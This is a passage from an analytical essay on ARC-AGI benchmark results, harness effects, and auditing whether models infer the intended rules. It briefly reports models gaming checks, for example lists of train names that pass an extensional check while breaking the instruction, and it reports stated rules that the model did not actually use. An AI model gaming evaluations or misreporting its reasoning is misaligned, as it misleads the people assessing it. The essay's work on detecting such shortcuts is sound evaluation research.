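The next table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in its table, but its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores Faisal reports, and Claude's is presumably an adapter score too.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
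|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two with the adapter. Claude may be better at writing notes for itself, which is useful but isn't the skill people usually have in mind when they cite an ARC score. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. Reports of ARC-AGI-3 scores should therefore name the harness, and a ranking based on one harness isn't enough to determine which model infers rules better.

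The identical scores on ARC-AGI-1 are curious, especially as two other Gemini 4 models also score exactly 98.5%. If all five fail the same task or two, those tasks may be faulty, or the models may be applying a reasonable rule that the task author didn't intend. Someone with access to the answers could easily check this.

The contest entries, which run offline, have improved almost as much. ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private set, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs scored highest, with 72.56%, and the grand prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

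### What high scores show about shortcuts

Replaying stored moves can't explain a score of 100% on hidden games, and pressing keys at random can't explain matching human action counts. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapter. To do that in an unfamiliar game, a model needs to predict fairly accurately what its actions will do.

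ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 similarly translated games into algebraic notation, and that it scored 30.2%. This is much better evidence of rule induction than a score alone. But a logical, compact rule can still be unintended. o3 also stated precise rules for ConceptARC, and many of them were about the order of the digits.

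For example, suppose a door in a game opens when the player touches a blue tile, and every blue tile is next to a wall. A model might write the rule "touching a tile beside a wall opens the door". It would win every level as efficiently as a model with the intended rule, until a level had a blue tile away from any wall.

Scores suggest that success on ARC-AGI-2's grid tasks doesn't always extend to ARC-AGI-3's games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the grid tasks but 2.55% on the games, and a DeepSeek model scored 78.1% and 5.81%. This pattern could come from heavy practice on ARC-style grids, weakness at exploring, or a harness that made it hard to keep track of earlier moves.

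No one seems to have published an audit of the rules models used in successful runs on ARC-AGI-3, or in the runs behind the latest ARC-AGI-2 scores. The closest work is ARC Prize's review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Both models were scoring below 1% at the time, so the review explains why they failed but provides little evidence of what a successful model has understood.

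An audit would be feasible because ARC Prize publishes replays of the runs and the standard harness keeps the model's notes in readable form. But the runs with the highest scores are the hardest to inspect, because they use the adapter, which preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read.

Another possibility is to have the model write its rules as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that does this, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Their 99% is weak evidence of ability, because the games were public and they reran low-scoring games on a second model and kept the better result. The programs are more useful. An auditor could run one on an altered level, with the blue tile moved away from the wall, and see whether it still predicts that the door will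 open.

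## Judging and reporting what was found

When a model's rule fails on an altered task, an auditor has to decide whether the model cheated or drew a reasonable conclusion that the original task didn't rule out. This decision affects the headline score, because whoever reports it must give answers reached by an unintended rule full, partial or no credit.

### When an unintended rule is a fault

A useful first question is whether the model broke an instruction. On the train tasks, some models submitted a list of labels. Helff and colleagues illustrate the task with a request for a minimal logic rule that captures "the key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". Neither a list of train names nor a disguised list of car names mentions any attributes, so both break the instruction. They pass only because the extensional check doesn't enforce it.

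ConceptARC has a task much like the invented row task, in which "take the middle-sized number" competes with "take the middle cell". The solver must output the colour in the middle of the input. Beger and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 instead treated the colours as digits, looking for the least frequent values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. If the input is 1 5 8, every value appears once, so this rule gives 5, which is also the middle cell. Claude stated a rule and applied it, as the task required, and the rule fitted the demonstrations and produced the right grid.

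The annotators labelled Claude's rule unintended. For the same task, they accepted o3's rule, which returns the element at index ⌊n/2⌋ of the list. The wording is odd, but the rule picks out the middle cell whatever the colours are.

Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack. The lists of train names are clear hacks, because nobody who asks for a rule about the trains' attributes wants their names. The digit rule isn't, because treating digits as quantities is a mistake only if the solver knows that they stand for colours. It may still fit the broad definition of specification gaming, since the author wanted the solver to use the concept of a middle. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework answers, but with the digit rule Claude is more like a student who gets the right answer by a method the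 teacher didn't have in mind. The teacher can't accuse that student of cheating, but also can't tell whether the student knows the method taught in the lesson.

Some rules fall between these cases. The prompt for the image version of ConceptARC stated that a single rule described all three transformations. A rule with a separate case for each demonstration arguably breaks that instruction, even though it contains no list of names.

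### Three views of the digit rule

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with the abstractions that the benchmark's designers intended, rather than as incorrect. This mismatch matters when people cite a high score as evidence of humanlike abstraction. It also matters in practice, they argue, because a system that shares people's concepts should more easily generalise and explain itself in ways that people understand. They accept that unfamiliar patterns can be welcome elsewhere, such as in research on protein sequences.

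o3 produced the right grid far more often when it stated the intended rule than when it stated an unintended one. But this comparison can't settle whether the intended concept matters, because the answer key comes from the intended rule. When the two rules give different outputs, the unintended rule's output is wrong by definition. A fairer test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on the key, such as whether models that state intended rules do better on unrelated tasks involving the same concepts. If models that rely on digit rules did just as well on those tasks, the intended concept would matter less than the benchmark's designers think.

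Others would accept any rule that fits the demonstrations and predicts new cases. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever its strategy differs from a person's. They argue that a model that adds numbers by a general algorithm no person uses would still be competent at addition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both reading human traits into models too easily and dismissing abilities that models achieve in an unfamiliar way.

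The errors that models make on ARC give some support for this view. LeGris and colleagues describe as "arguably equally valid" those rules that fit every demonstration but give a different test output from the intended rule. Of the errors the researchers could explain, such rules accounted for 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and 6.7% for the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore come from rules that fit the demonstrations. The share is still small, though the researchers' search would miss many rules unlike the intended one.

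However, the argument doesn't justify every unintended rule. Millière and Rathkopf require a strategy to be robust and general, and they wouldn't count a lookup table of memorised sums as competence. Claude's density rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack doesn't meet their standard, because it fails when the upper shape is a plus sign. o3's five-step procedure for isolating a repeating pattern might meet it. The digit rule is fragile because it works only while the author happens to assign the digits in the same order, and that is a weakness whether or not a person would have thought of the rule.

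A good test of this defence would be to add a demonstration that contradicts the digit rule. A solver making a reasonable inference from limited evidence should then drop the rule and look for another. If models kept the rule and added an exception for the new example, the defence would be much weaker. A tester could also tell the model that the digits are arbitrary names for colours. If the model still sorted them, ambiguity would no longer explain why it used the rule.

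Mistakes by task designers, a third proposed explanation, are too rare to explain why about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Beger and colleagues found a misplaced cell in a demonstration for one of ConceptARC's "order" tasks, but leaving that task out changed no model's accuracy by more than half a point. In the newer ConceptARC-100, the first review found faults in 6.2% of the tasks.

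The encoding is harder to defend, because the researchers chose to present colours as digits and then treated the use of digits as a shortcut. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the people saw pictures rather than digits. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which a similar mismatch apparently reversed a result. One study found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

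Even so, the digits rarely made the intended rule impossible to find. In the text version, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 items (94.6%). Giving people the digits would help show how much the encoding contributes to unintended rules. Only about 4% of the human rules that the annotators could classify were unintended. If that share rose to around 20% with digits, as it was for o3, the encoding would be the main cause.

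These views overlap more than they seem to. A digit rule undermines the claim that a score measures the intended concept, even though it isn't misconduct by the model. It seems best to record such rules as unintended, and to call a rule a "fault" only if it breaks an instruction or fails after a small change to the task.

### How models group the tasks internally

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether models organise ARC-style tasks by the benchmark's concepts, using the 1,600 tasks of ConceptARC-100 and models whose internal states they could read. If the models did, those concepts would look like a natural standard for judging the models' rules.

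They recorded each layer's hidden state, the list of numbers it passes on, right after the model read the third demonstration. For each task, they averaged these lists over eight different sets of demonstrations, then subtracted the average over all tasks. This gave one list per task and layer. They compared tasks by cosine distance, which is small when two lists point in similar directions.

Each task has four labels: its layout, the selector that picks out some of the objects, the action performed on them, and the concept. For a task tᵢ, let tⱼ be a task with the same label and tₖ a task with a different one. The separation for that kind of label is the probability that

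d(tᵢ, tⱼ) < d(tᵢ, tₖ).

A separation of 50% is what chance would give, and 100% would mean that tasks with the same label are always closer together.

Suppose task A recolours the objects inside a container, task B recolours the objects above a line, and task C deletes the objects inside a container. A and B share an action, while A and C share a concept. If A is closer to B than to C, the comparison counts as a success for action and a failure for concept.

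The next table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B at layer 39, where separation by action peaked, and for VARC, the small network that learns a list of numbers for each task.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Both models grouped tasks by action more than by the benchmark's concepts. This could be because tasks with the same action look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only pairs of tasks with the same kind of layout and similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Separation by action fell only to 71.6%. Using a list of visual features instead of the model's hidden states gave about 60% under the same restriction.

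They conclude that models form abstractions of operations that carry over between quite different tasks, which counts against treating the designers' concepts as the only abstractions worth having. But they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because they haven't shown that the models use this structure to solve tasks. They suggest shifting a task's representation towards another cluster and checking whether the model's output changes to match. If shifting a "delete" task's representation towards the "recolour" cluster led the model to recolour objects, that would be good evidence that the representation affects the answer.

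The gap between action and concept also needs careful interpretation, because half of ConceptARC's concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are actions. For those tasks, the two kinds of label gave much the same separation. The gap comes from concepts about spatial relations, such as "inside and outside", where separation by action reached about 76%.

More importantly, the analysis can't distinguish the intended rule from most of the shortcuts described earlier. "Recolour the bottom shape" and "recolour the shape with the lowest density" involve the same action but select the shape differently, and the models separated selectors less than any other label. This low figure doesn't show that the models select objects badly, because it was measured before they had written any reasoning.

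No comparable result exists for people. An annotator choosing from a list of the 16 concepts (or "other") identified the intended one for 96.75% of the tasks, so the concepts are easy to recognise. Someone who sorted the tasks freely might still group them by operation, as the models did.

### A score that requires the intended rule

The labels from the ConceptARC study can be turned into a combined score, which counts an item only if the solver produced the right grid and stated the intended rule:

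combined score = accuracy × share of right grids with the intended rule.

For o3 with text, this is 75.6% × 72.7% = 55.0%. The table's last column gives a more lenient score that accepts any rule that fits the demonstrations. For people, the low end of each range assumes that none of the 18.8% of rules the annotators couldn't classify would have qualified, and the high end assumes that all of them would have.

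| Solver | Right grid | Intended rule, among right grids | Combined score | Right grid with any rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| People (images) | 73.0% | 74.0–92.8% | 54.0–67.7% | 56.4–70.1% |

On accuracy, o3 is 2.6 points ahead of people. If the unclassified human rules resembled the others, people's combined score would be about 66.5%, more than 11 points above o3's. Their lenient score would be about 69.4%, almost level with o3's. So o3 can look better than people, about as good, or clearly worse, depending on how the scoring treats unintended rules.

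Gemini was 5 points more accurate than Claude, but their combined scores were nearly equal, at 210 and 212 items out of 480.

Neither the text comparison nor the image comparison with people isolates the ability to find a rule. People saw pictures, while text is an easier format for the models. When the models were also given pictures, their combined scores were about 20% for o3, 5% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. These are all far below the human range, but much of the gap comes from misreading the pictures.

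A combined score needs rules only for correct grids, which is an advantage because human rules were collected only for those. Its main drawback is that a solver that finds the rule but colours a cell wrongly scores zero, the same as one that never finds the rule. This is why Claude's combined score is 11 points below o3's, although the two models stated the intended rule about equally often. A report should therefore give the share of items with the intended rule alongside the combined score.

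### Which checks catch which shortcuts

Every check described so far misses some kinds of shortcut. For each of the main kinds, the table lists checks that are likely to catch it and checks that can miss it.

| Shortcut | Checks that catch it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of labels, plain or disguised | Renaming the objects; trying the answer on new examples | Checking labels on the listed examples |
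| A rule about the order of colour digits | Reading the stated rule; running the same rule on a recoloured copy | Renaming objects; re-running the model on a recoloured copy; more test inputs with the same digit order |
| A rule about a correlated feature, such as car length or density | Reading the stated rule; inputs on which the feature and the intended property differ | Renaming objects; recolouring; more test inputs that keep the correlation |
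| A separate case for each demonstration | A limit on the length of the rule; new examples | Renaming objects; checking the rule on the demonstrations |
| A long procedure that never mentions the concept | Reading the stated rule | New test inputs, if the procedure works on them |
| A guess among a few plausible outputs | Many test inputs per task | A single test input, especially with two attempts |
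| An answer copied from the prompt | A false hint; forcing an early answer | Reading the reasoning, if the model doesn't mention the copying |
| An answer memorised from a published task | Newly written tasks | Repeated runs on the same public tasks |
| A pattern in the answer options | A solver that sees only the options | Accuracy on the ordinary test set |
| A stated rule that the model didn't use | Comparing the rule with the model's wrong grids; asking for other uses of the rule | Reading the rule next to a right grid |

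If a model writes its rule as a program, a tester can run it on renamed objects, recoloured grids and inputs for which likely rival rules give different outputs. This would catch most of the shortcuts in the first four rows with little human labour. Someone still has to read the program to notice whether it works for an odd reason. Copied and memorised answers need separate tests, because a model can write a good program after finding the answer some other way.

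### What a report should state

Readers can't interpret a shortcut rate or a combined score without some basic facts about how the researchers produced it. The most important are:

- The denominator of every percentage. Unintended rules made up 21% of the rules behind o3's right grids, 29% of its rules on all items and 33% of its rules that fitted the demonstrations. All three figures come from the same labels.
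- An interval, and what it assumes. Treating the 480 items as independent, a 95% interval for o3's combined score runs from 50.5% to 59.4%. But each set of three items shares its demonstrations. If the three always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 160 observations and the interval would widen to about 47% to 62%.
- The number of runs, and how far they agree on individual tasks. For PotARCin, which tests five uses of each rule, Beger and colleagues divided the number of tasks a model passed in both runs by the number it passed in at least one. The result ranged from 0.49 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They avoided reporting a standard deviation over two runs, because it would suggest perfect stability whenever the totals happened to match.
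- The reasoning effort, the tools and the number of tokens used. o3's combined score with text ranged from 45.8% to 55.0% across the four combinations of low or medium effort, with or without Python. The name of a setting isn't enough, since Claude Opus 4.6 used far more tokens than the other models on PotARCin's new tasks, although all of them were set to low effort.
- How reliable the judges are. A report should give their agreement, Cohen's kappa and the number of cases they both labelled, and state whether they knew who had written each rule. It should also estimate how much their errors matter. If 8% of the labels on o3's right grids were wrong at random, which would produce roughly the agreement that the annotators had, its true combined score would be about 58% instead of 55%.
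- How the scoring program reads an answer. When Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in other formats, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%.
- Which rule counts as intended, and what happens when another rule fits. Beger and colleagues state that PotARCin's labels are relative to a designated rule. A report that publishes the designated rules and the models' own rules lets readers who disagree with the labels recalculate the score.
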